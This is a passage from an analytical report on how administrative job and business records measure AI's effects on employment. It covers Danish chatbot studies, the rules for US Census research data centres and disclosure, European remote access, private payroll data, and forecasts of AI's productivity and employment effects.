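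The 2% bound on hours does not rule out a 3% time saving per user, even if all the saved time becomes shorter hours. Chatbot use is about 35 percentage points higher at workplaces that encourage it than at others. If each extra user worked 3% fewer hours as a result, total hours at the encouraging workplaces would fall by about 1% relative to the others (0.35 × 3%), which is well within the bound.

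The bound on young workers' share of jobs is more informative. The share fell by at most a third of a point more at encouraging workplaces than at others. If all the lost jobs belonged to young workers, who hold about 8% of jobs, Meng and Chen's formula gives a loss of at most

0.0033 / (1 − 0.08 + 0.0033) ≈ 0.36%

of all jobs, or about 4.5% of young workers' jobs. That is only about a third of the extra time saved. Had these workplaces converted all of the extra time into cuts among young staff, they would have lost about 13% of their young workers' jobs, and the registers would have shown it.

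On the same basis, the American household survey is compatible with employers converting up to 108% of the time saved (0.39 / 0.36). The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they come from different models and the Danish one assumes that the extra users save as much time as the average user. If chatbot use were only 30 percentage points higher at workplaces that encourage it, the Danish limit would rise from about a third of the time saved to about 40%.

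Humlum and Vestergaard's limit on job turnover is looser. They rule out differences of more than 0.5% of employment a month in workplaces' job creation and destruction rates. That adds up to about 6% of jobs over a year, so encouraging workplaces could have replaced noticeably more of their staff than others while total hours stayed the same.

None of these bounds covers AI agents, and chatbot use has grown since the Danish records ended. In the United States, the share of work hours that people report saving rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in spring 2026. Full conversion of those savings would therefore now cause a fall more than a third larger than at the end of the Danish study.

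## Who can get access to the data, and what prevents better linkage?

Economists can use confidential US job and business records if they live in the US, have an approved project, and pass a background check. They usually have to work inside a secure facility. In Denmark and Sweden, approved researchers log in from their own offices. The obstacles to better linkage are mostly legal and administrative. US states control the job records, tax law limits who may see business data, and private companies hold the best information on who pays for AI.

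### From application to publication in the United States

A secure research environment is a controlled facility or remote system where approved researchers analyse confidential records and can take out only results that have been checked. The main American ones are the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, most of which are on college campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. An economist at an American university might want to use one to find out whether firms that report using AI hire fewer young people.

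Two parts of the US Code govern what researchers may do with Census Bureau data. Title 13 limits the bureau's records to statistical uses, forbids publications that identify a person or business, and lets only sworn people see individual records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). Title 26, the tax code, permits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to share tax return information with the bureau only for structuring the census and for related statistics. The bureau tells applicants that most of its data on businesses contain tax information, so a project that uses those data usually falls under both laws.

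The US Census Bureau can swear in outside researchers only to help with its own work, so an applicant must show that her project would benefit the bureau's programmes. She must also show that public data couldn't answer her question. Studying whether AI reduces employment among young people isn't enough by itself, but testing how accurately firms answer the bureau's questions about AI probably would be.

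The stages below come from the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* and the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026).

1. She drafts the application with the local centre's administrator and submits it through a portal shared by 16 statistical agencies. The Census Bureau decides within 12 weeks. Other bodies that supply the data may also have to approve, which takes longer.
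2. After approval she applies for sworn status, with fingerprints, an online background check and an interview. This takes at least three to four months. The oath binds her for life, and disclosing confidential information carries a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.
3. She works at a terminal with no hard drive, internet or e-mail. She can't take handwritten notes out of the room or discuss unreleased results with her co-authors outside it. Browsing the records out of curiosity is a crime.
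4. She asks for the results she wants to publish, and officials check that they don't reveal anything about a particular person or firm. She should allow about six weeks.
5. She publishes with a disclaimer that the views are not the bureau's. She also owes the bureau at least one working paper and a technical report that would let others repeat the work.

If she applies on 1 January and each stage takes the time given above, with four months for the background check, she can start in late July. After six months of analysis and six weeks of review, she can show her results to outsiders in March of the following year. If her newest job records were nine months old when she applied, the most recent hiring in her results will be almost two years old by then.

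The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly, but the research data centre they use may, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*. Other agencies set their own prices. BEA, which calculates US gross domestic product, expected to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal 2027. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 and may add $1,800 for the background check.

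These rules exclude most of the world's economists. Applicants must have lived in the US for three of the past five years and have the backing of an American institution. Nobody may work on a project from abroad, and researchers who work outside the country for three months have their sworn status suspended. Some projects qualify for remote access within the US, but projects that use tax information do not, so research on firms nearly always requires travelling to a centre. The IRS runs a separate programme that gives outside researchers secure access to tax records, and it planned to take applications in September 2026.

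### What may leave the room

Every published figure needs enough people or firms behind it, and for business data no single firm may account for too much of the total. The rule also applies to groups that a reader could work out by subtraction. Suppose she publishes average headcount growth of 2.0% for 40 equally large firms, and then 1.5% for the same firms without one that she considers an outlier. Anyone can calculate the missing firm's growth:

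40 × 2.0 − 39 × 1.5 = 21.5%

Officials keep track of everything a project releases, so a researcher can't avoid this check by splitting her results into several requests. The estimates from the ADP payroll data changed considerably depending on which firms were included, and a researcher in a federal centre would have to limit how many such robustness tests she published.

The bureau reviews requests faster if they contain only an estimate's sign and statistical significance. This works for conference talks but is a poor way to report a null result, because it leaves out the confidence interval.

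Repeating someone else's study is slow. A second team must make its own application, and the bureau will copy datasets from the first project only if the second is approved for the same data, which for job records includes the same states. The original team can reopen a finished project if a journal's referees ask for more work, but only twice, for up to a year each time, and without adding new data. These rules protect the records from people who no longer need them, but they make it harder to update findings about a technology that changes every few months.

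### The 2026 ban on adding noise

Most people who use American job records see only the Census Bureau's public tables. *Quarterly Workforce Indicators*, which Meng and Chen used to compare young workers' losses across three periods, reports employment and hiring by age, industry and place. To protect employers, the bureau has for decades multiplied each one's figures by a random number close to 1. If this typically changes an employer's figure by 10%, the published figure for a single employer is off by about 10%. For 100 employers of equal size, the errors mostly cancel:

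10% / √100 = 1%

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to new official statistics. The department said the reason was accuracy, since users had complained that noise made statistics less trustworthy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives two permitted alternatives. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by combining age groups. Suppression means withholding a figure, and is a last resort.

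To protect a sensitive figure, a statistical bureau must also withhold other figures that would reveal it. Suppose a state has 500 young hires, with 300 in retail, 180 in health and 20 in software. If the bureau withholds only the software figure, readers can work it out by subtracting the other two from the total, so the bureau must also hide the total or a second industry's figure. Goldschlag reports that about 28% of the state-level figures in the Census survey of firms' AI use are suppressed.

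In the Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data*, a former Census Bureau economist acknowledges that agencies have often been too cautious about releasing data, but argues that banning noise without changing the privacy laws will lead them to publish less. That seems right for research on AI, because the groups of interest, such as workers aged 22 to 24 in one industry and state, are small.

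The job tables haven't changed yet. The Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality* reports that they rely on data states supply voluntarily and that about a dozen of the state agreements require noise, so the bureau will keep using it until the states agree to new terms. Other data have already been affected. In August the bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 one-year figures from the American Community Survey, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026). That survey showed a much smaller gap for young workers than ADP's data did.

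The order doesn't cover working papers or research done in the federal centres. A study like Tucker's for the Census Bureau could still use noise, but outsiders would have less information in public tables to check it against. Jarosz and her co-authors expect more researchers to apply to the centres as a result, and note that users already worry about cost and capacity, especially at smaller institutions.

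### Remote access in Europe

European systems differ mainly in where researchers work and who checks the results.

| Country | How researchers reach the data | Who approves | Who checks results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Remote login to Statistics Denmark's servers | Statistics Denmark, which authorises institutions as well as projects | The researchers, with spot checks by the office |
| Sweden | Remote login to Statistics Sweden's MONA system | Statistics Sweden, after ethical review where the law requires it | Mainly the researchers |
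| France | A sealed terminal with a fingerprint reader, from the secure data centre CASD | The owner of the data and a national committee on statistical secrecy | Staff, before release |
| Germany | A visit to a research data centre, or code that the centre runs | The Institute for Employment Research and the responsible ministry | Staff, before release |
| Britain | The statistics office's Secure Research Service | A panel that accredits projects, plus accreditation of each researcher | Staff, before release |

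The German row covers the employment histories held by the Institute for Employment Research, which many studies of German jobs use. Some of the institute's access points are at foreign universities, including in the US, so the data are more accessible from abroad than American records are.

Researchers using Danish and Swedish data avoid the weeks of waiting that American researchers face each time they want a result. Lodefalk and colleagues, who used MONA for their study of young Swedish workers, could therefore run many versions of an estimate without queuing for clearance. But the statistics office may discover a leak only after it has happened. Denmark discourages carelessness by penalising institutions, so one researcher's mistake can cause colleagues to lose access too.

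Foreign researchers can join Nordic projects, usually through a local institution. The Danish chatbot study has one author at the University of Chicago and one at the University of Copenhagen. An economist based in Copenhagen couldn't do the same with American records, except by working on results that someone in the US had already gotten cleared for release. European statistics offices commonly charge for preparing the data, though, and a graduate student without a grant may be unable to pay.

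### What is missing, and what is late

Access doesn't help when the variable was never recorded. For example, researchers with full access to American state wage records still can't count junior programmers, because most of those records don't include occupation. Lodefalk and colleagues write that the US has no register comparable to Sweden's and that researchers there must rely on private payroll and résumé data. That is a little too strong, because the state records also follow nearly all workers between employers, though quarterly instead of monthly.

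Delays in the data are also a serious problem when the technology is new. The Danish firms' accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended a month after ChatGPT's release, so their study couldn't test whether revenue per worker rose. This gap should close without a new survey, because the 2024 survey responses already include the identifiers needed to link them to later accounts.

In the US, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators appear about three quarters after the period they describe. The Census Bureau included a question about AI spending in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which would allow a much better measure than a yes-or-no answer. But in mid-2026 the survey's newest published results were for 2023. At that pace, the first official figures on AI spending will arrive in 2027 or 2028.

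Data arrive late because firms take time to file and agencies take time to correct errors and match files. These delays seldom protect anyone's privacy, and agencies could shorten some of them with more staff. Denmark updates its job register continuously, which shows that linked records needn't be years old.

### Relying on private companies

Private data fill these gaps quickly. The August 2026 version of the ADP study, for example, already covered June. The clients of companies like ADP are unrepresentative, which researchers can partly correct by reweighting, but they can't prevent a company from withdrawing its data. Goldschlag, who worked at the Census Bureau before joining the Economic Innovation Group, points out that a business may decide at any time that publishing statistics no longer makes business sense. A government series can also change or end, but usually with notice and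 some public debate. If ADP ended its arrangement with the researchers, the best-known series on young workers and AI would stop.

Companies also have an interest in the findings. Ramp sells a service for controlling business spending, and its employees co-wrote the study that found faster growth at firms spending heavily on AI. AI companies would benefit from evidence that their products help workers instead of replacing them, and they decide which conversations to count and how to classify them. This doesn't show that anyone has distorted a result, and the automation measure that best predicts losses among young American workers comes from Anthropic's own logs, even though that finding is unfavorable to the company. But outsiders can't rerun the classification on the original conversations.

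Disputes about private data are also hard to settle. For example, ADP's payroll data contradict Lambert and Schindler's result on remote work, but nobody outside the ADP team can find out why unless ADP agrees. Access through a federal centre is slow, but any qualified American researcher can apply on the same terms.

Researchers could bring private files into the federal system, where others could eventually use them under supervision. The Census Bureau would first have to assign its Protected Identification Keys to the payroll records. This costs at least $25,000 per dataset, and every owner of the data must sign an agreement. Loading the files then typically takes about six weeks. ADP or Ramp would also have to provide the identifying details they currently remove, and I expect that to be a bigger obstacle than the fee.

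### Adding occupations to American job records

Goldschlag's most useful proposal is to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. One source is the personal tax return, on which Americans write their occupation. Economists at the IRS, the Census Bureau and several universities have already converted these entries into standard codes on a large scale, and the bureau could match the codes to each person's job records.

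Tax returns describe people rather than jobs, though. A student might wait tables until June, start as a programmer in September, and write "programmer" on the return she files the next spring. If the bureau applied that entry to the whole year, its records would list her as a programmer at the restaurant. Such errors would be most common among people starting their careers, the group that matters most here. The tax code also restricts what the IRS may share, so the project needs approval in addition to programming work.

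Employers could instead report occupations with their quarterly wage records, as Washington State now requires. This attaches the occupation to the job, but Goldschlag expects standardising the process across states to be difficult. The codes could also go out of date, as they often do in Denmark.

Goldschlag argues that job tables with occupations would remove the need for official partnerships with payroll companies. The tables would be accurate enough for this, but they would still run about three quarters behind. To reduce the delay, he separately proposes using the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states forward the reports at least twice a month. However, Congress created the directory to help collect child support, and the law restricts its use for research on other subjects.

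### Connecting AI use to job records

The Census Bureau already holds firms' answers about AI and the same firms' job records. Linking the two would show whether hiring changes at firms that say they use AI, without any exposure score. Chequer and colleagues' study of wage statements shows that such links are feasible. There is still no regular data product that covers the whole economy and that other researchers can use.

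The link would have weaknesses, because few businesses answer the fortnightly survey and firms that choose AI would still differ from the rest. Adding questions also has drawbacks. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that the bureau weighs each new question against the burden on respondents, and that it can pick the wrong technology to ask about. It added a question on self-checkout to the 2017 Economic Census, but one chain skipped ahead to newer technology and others abandoned self-checkout.

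AI companies could supply better information on intensity of use. Goldschlag proposes that they share lists of business customers with the statistical agencies, which would match them to employers much as the Census Bureau already matches patent holders. Title 13 limits the bureau to statistical uses of the data, which offers companies some reassurance. But customers' contracts may forbid sharing, and a firm that uses an AI model through a cloud provider may appear only on the provider's list. A customer's account also covers the whole firm, whereas official industry codes describe individual workplaces.

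### Who would coordinate and pay?

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on work. The plan and two bills in Congress would bring this research together in an AI Workforce Research Hub. Through a hub, agencies could agree on common definitions and avoid duplicating work, but coordination alone wouldn't change the tax code or the states' agreements.

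Senators have also asked the agencies to count the hires, job adverts and layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that a bipartisan pair of lawmakers was pressing for more data. Goldschlag supports adding such questions to the government's monthly survey of job openings, but only temporarily, because the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is for its managers to tell which changes came from AI.

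In December 2026, better labour data were still only a recommendation. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that a task force convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker NVIDIA included them among 19 recommendations to design or carry out, ideally within 12 to 24 months.

The statistical agencies would have to improve linkage with less money. The American Statistical Association calculates that eight of them have lost at least 18% of their purchasing power since fiscal 2009, and the administration's 2027 budget request would cut most of their budgets further. The administration has also proposed moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the Department of Commerce, which already houses the Census Bureau. Sharing a department might make joint projects easier to arrange, but Title 26 would still determine whether the bureau's staff could see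 business records that contain tax information.

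## How should forecasts of AI's economic effects use these records?

Administrative records are most useful to forecasters for estimating how employers respond to a given amount of AI use. Forecasters can use them to measure how quickly firms adopt AI, whether pay follows productivity and how far hiring falls. They still have to make assumptions about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and what new work it will create, because the records don't contain that information.

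### The range of forecasts

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute part of this disagreement to the lack of evidence about how labour markets absorb a new technology in its first years.

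Most forecasts from 2026 fall between those two. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast in every group was US GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official forecasts. Asked to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists gave such rapid progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

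On 5 December 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' continuously updated *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put US employment in 2030 at 0.9% below its 2025 level, with the middle half of the distribution running from 6.2% below to 3.2% above. For a scenario in which AI stops improving on benchmark tests, the median forecast was a rise of 0.9%. Forecasters therefore seem to think that further progress in AI will lower employment in 2030 by about 1.8% of its 2025 level, though 42 people answered the first question and 36 the second.

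*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Its model divides jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work, about 62% of US employment) and all others. The pay row below combines two of the paper's figures.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
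|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay relative to other pay, compared with no AI | −0.7% | −6% | −34% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the range that Amodei, the head of the company behind the institute, gave for unemployment.

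### The arithmetic of a productivity forecast

Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity start from one formula:

productivity gain = share of economic activity affected × average cost saving

If AI makes tasks that account for 10% of a firm's costs 30% cheaper, the firm saves 3%. For a whole economy, economists usually split the affected share into the tasks AI could do and the fraction of those that are worth automating. They then multiply by labour's share of the value produced, because the savings are on labour costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers that Acemoglu and two French economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, put into the same formula:

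- Acemoglu: 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66% over ten years
- Aghion and Bunel: 60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8% over ten years

Every input in the second line is higher, and the differences multiply to a factor of ten. The first two inputs, which determine how much of the economy AI reaches, account for a factor of about 6.5, while the size of the saving and labour's share account for about 1.6. Better evidence on how widely firms use AI would therefore narrow the gap more than another experiment on how much time it saves.

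The formula gives a rise in the level of productivity, so growth returns to normal once the rise is complete. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast, Arnon (2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of US GDP but will raise productivity and GDP by only 1.5% by 2035. Arnon estimates the permanent effect on annual growth at under 0.04 percentage points.

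Forecasts of TFP and GDP aren't interchangeable. In the substantial scenario, AI raises TFP by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%. Most of the difference comes from a 13.8% increase in capital, mainly computing equipment. Since capital earns 40% of income in the model, that adds about 5 points to GDP. The 13.8% depends on an assumed value for how easily the economy can build more capital.

### Inputs that records can supply

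Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from mid-2026 measurements. They estimate from Claude usage that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, and assume, mostly from the Census Bureau's survey of firms, that workers use it in 10% of the instances of those tasks. With the modest scenario's cost saving of 0.30 in logs and a labour share of 60%, AI would so far have raised TFP by

14% × 10% × 0.30 × 60% ≈ 0.25%

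Forecasters could not reliably detect an effect that small in company accounts. On these assumptions, they should expect to find none in 2026, whichever scenario comes next.

The starting point is uncertain. The first two figures imply that workers use AI in 1.4% of the economy's work, while American workers said they used generative AI for 6.3% of their hours in spring 2026. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because an hour spent with a chatbot may include a lot of work the chatbot didn't do. But if the workers' figure is closer to the truth, AI already affects more work than it does in the modest scenario for 2030.

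When AI reduces demand for an occupation, its workers can lose pay or jobs, and the slower pay adjusts, the more jobs they lose. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual and market-clearing pay closes in a year, a middle value they chose because the evidence conflicts. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in a job, but the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity. Linked employer-employee data separate the two groups, so researchers could estimate how fast pay adjusts for each. The flat starting pay of young hires in the ADP data could mean that pay adjusts slowly, or that demand fell less than the employment figures suggest.

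In the model, 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month in normal times, so an employer that replaced nobody would shrink by about 7% a year without dismissing anyone. The 3.9% fall in cognitive jobs in the substantial scenario could therefore come entirely from employers not replacing workers who leave. Records of new hires should show such a change well before records of layoffs or benefit claims do.

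Korinek and colleagues calculate from matched household surveys that one in seven unemployed people who find work move between cognitive and other occupations. Among those who had cognitive jobs, 28% of sales and office workers move to other occupations, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. Linking benefit claims to later wage records could show how long the move takes and how much pay people lose. Past moves are an uncertain guide because AI could put many people from the same occupations out of work at once. Korinek and colleagues say nobody can estimate this precisely until AI has displaced a significant share of workers.

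Researchers can use records to measure the delay between a firm's adoption of AI and any change in its staff. Older technologies give a rough idea of how long an occupation takes to shrink. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* quotes a forecaster's example, in which employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after their work had become practically obsolete. That is a fall of about 13% a year, which is fast for an occupation but much slower than the change in technology.

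### Inputs that records can't supply

The scenarios assume that AI will affect 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030. Those values come from ratings of what language models could do, and payroll records cannot improve on them.

New tasks are almost as hard to forecast. The modest scenario assumes that one new task appears for every two that AI automates, the substantial scenario one for every four, and the extreme scenario none. The first ratio matches an estimate for the US from 1987 to 2017, but between 1947 and 1987 new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones. Job records contain occupation codes, which don't change when an accountant starts spending a day a week checking AI's output. The Danish survey found new tasks because it included questions about them. Forecasters would need to repeat such surveys and link them to records to learn whether the new tasks create jobs or just fill the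 time of existing staff.

### How past predictions turned out

In its fortnightly survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, so expected use can be compared with the use firms report six months later. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, makes this comparison for 2023 to 2026. On average, expected use was within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. A 2-point error is larger relative to actual use when 7% of firms use AI, as in early 2025, than when 21% do.

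In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Assuming no growth would have been nearly as accurate. Adoption then briefly exceeded expectations. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. The share was about 18% when they answered, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the firms' own forecast. Firms in finance and professional services, where many of the exposed jobs are, still underestimated how fast their use would grow.

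Predicting AI's effects seems harder than predicting whether a firm will use it. Highfill and Samuels compared firms' reasons for adopting AI in 2016–18 with later outcomes in their industries. Industries where firms adopted AI to automate labour had no significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth, though they used more capital. Industries where firms adopted it to expand their range of goods or services had faster productivity growth. The comparison is coarse because it uses industry averages, which include firms that never adopted AI. Linking each firm's stated reason to its own payroll and accounts would be a much better test.

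In the survey by Davis and colleagues, executives in four countries predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. That productivity gain is nearly five times the 0.29% they estimated for the previous three years, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). US executives predicted a 1.2% cut in employment, while US employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The forecasts run until around the start of 2029, so their accuracy is not yet known.

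A fall of 0.7% is too small to detect in total employment, but researchers could compare firms that predicted cuts with firms that didn't. About 20% of executives expected AI to reduce jobs. If their firms account for nearly all of the average cut, they expect to lose about 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5% of their staff. If researchers could link all 6,000 firms to payroll records, and three-year headcount growth had a standard deviation of 35 points, comparing the 1,200 firms that predicted cuts with the other 4,800 would usually detect a gap of about 3 points. That is just enough to detect the predicted cut. Firms that predicted cuts may have been in trouble anyway, so researchers would also need data on their earlier growth.

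Productivity forecasts can be checked earlier. The American executives who estimated a 1.8% gain for 2025 expect AI to raise output per worker by 3.0% in 2026, according to their survey's *AI Survey Appendix*. Their firms' 2026 accounts will be available long before 2029.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have usually been too low, unlike firms' early forecasts of adoption, which were too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been much too cautious and AI experts somewhat too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and their errors were slight. This is a reason to take their forecasts of capabilities seriously, but it is little help in judging Amodei's forecast of unemployment, which depends as much on employers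 as on AI.

### Are small effects so far the best guide?

Considerable evidence supports extrapolating from the records. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effects on the labour market and aggregate productivity have been small so far, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. Many economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues also expected delays, because electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. But slow diffusion is a reason to expect large effects to come late, not a reason to expect small ones.

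A stronger argument against explosive growth rests on the conditions it would require rather than on past data. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Such growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, AI that speeds up research, and people who keep spending on the goods that become cheap to produce instead of on care, housing or anything else that still needs workers or scarce materials. They consider 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline, which is still very fast, since an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years.

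One objection to relying on these records is that they describe older and weaker AI systems. The Danish job data end in December 2024, before AI agents had spread through firms. The delay matters more the faster AI use grows. In the substantial scenario, the share of work affected rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 12% in 2030. At a steady growth rate, that share would double about every 14 months, and a two-year-old record would reflect only about 30% of current use. The figure would be about 55% in the modest scenario and 17% in the extreme one.

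Carollo and colleagues report small effects but also write that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us". Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects so far fit either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, so the job records available in 2026 can't show which one the economy is in.

For forecasting, the response per unit of AI use is more useful than the total effect in these records. In the substantial scenario, AI cuts the time needed for an affected task by 36% and affects 12% of tasks, so it saves about 4.3% of all work. The Danish records suggest that workplaces encouraging chatbots turned at most about a third of the time they saved into cuts among young staff. If that limit held for all staff, AI would eliminate at most about 1.4% of jobs by 2030. If employers turned all of the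 saved time into cuts, it would eliminate about 4.3%.

The dispute is then about whether the Danish limit will still hold when AI does more work by itself. About half of conversations with Claude's chatbot look like automation, compared with about three-quarters of uses through the API, which lets other software call the model. If firms move from the chatbot to the API, the share of saved time that becomes job cuts could rise well above a third. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Evidence on how employers respond should therefore help narrow the disagreement, provided that researchers keep re-estimating those responses as AI systems change.

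### What to watch in the job records

Forecasters would learn most by comparing firms that adopted AI at different times, each measured the same length of time after adoption. Suppose that one year after adoption, junior employment is 1% lower at firms that started in 2024 and 4% lower at firms that started in 2026. Newer systems would then seem to have larger effects, and the 2024 figure would be a poor basis for forecasts. If both groups show a 1% fall after one year but the 2024 group shows 3% after two, the effect builds slowly, and forecasters should expect more of it from existing systems. If the fall stays at 1% for both groups, extrapolating from that figure looks right.

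Later adopters may differ from earlier ones, and a recession in 2027 could make newer AI look more harmful than it is. To separate AI's effects from the economy's, researchers would need to compare adopters with similar firms that don't use AI, but such firms are becoming scarce. They will probably compare heavy and light users instead.

| What researchers could measure | Favours extrapolating small effects | Favours larger effects to come |
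|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | Recovers as interest rates fall, with or without AI | Keeps falling, and faster at heavy users of AI |
| Age of the workers affected | Stays at 22 to 25 | Spreads to people in their thirties |
| Pay of new hires in exposed jobs | Keeps pace with other jobs | Falls behind by several percent |
| Time that displaced workers need to find a job | Stays near its usual level | Lengthens, especially for managers and professionals |
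| Output per worker at heavy users | Rises no faster than at similar firms | Rises faster while headcount falls |

Each of these signs could be a false alarm. A recession also reduces hiring and lengthens job searches, so the strongest evidence would be differences between heavy and light users of AI within the same industry.

These measures also differ in the smallest change they can detect. In the substantial scenario, cognitive jobs are down 3.9% by 2030 and other jobs are up 4.6%, a gap of 8.5 points. An American index as precise as the Norwegian monthly one, with a standard error of about 2 points, would usually detect a gap of 5.6 points or more. It would detect the substantial scenario by 2030, probably late in the period because the effects accelerate. It would almost certainly miss the modest scenario, where the gap is just over 1 point.
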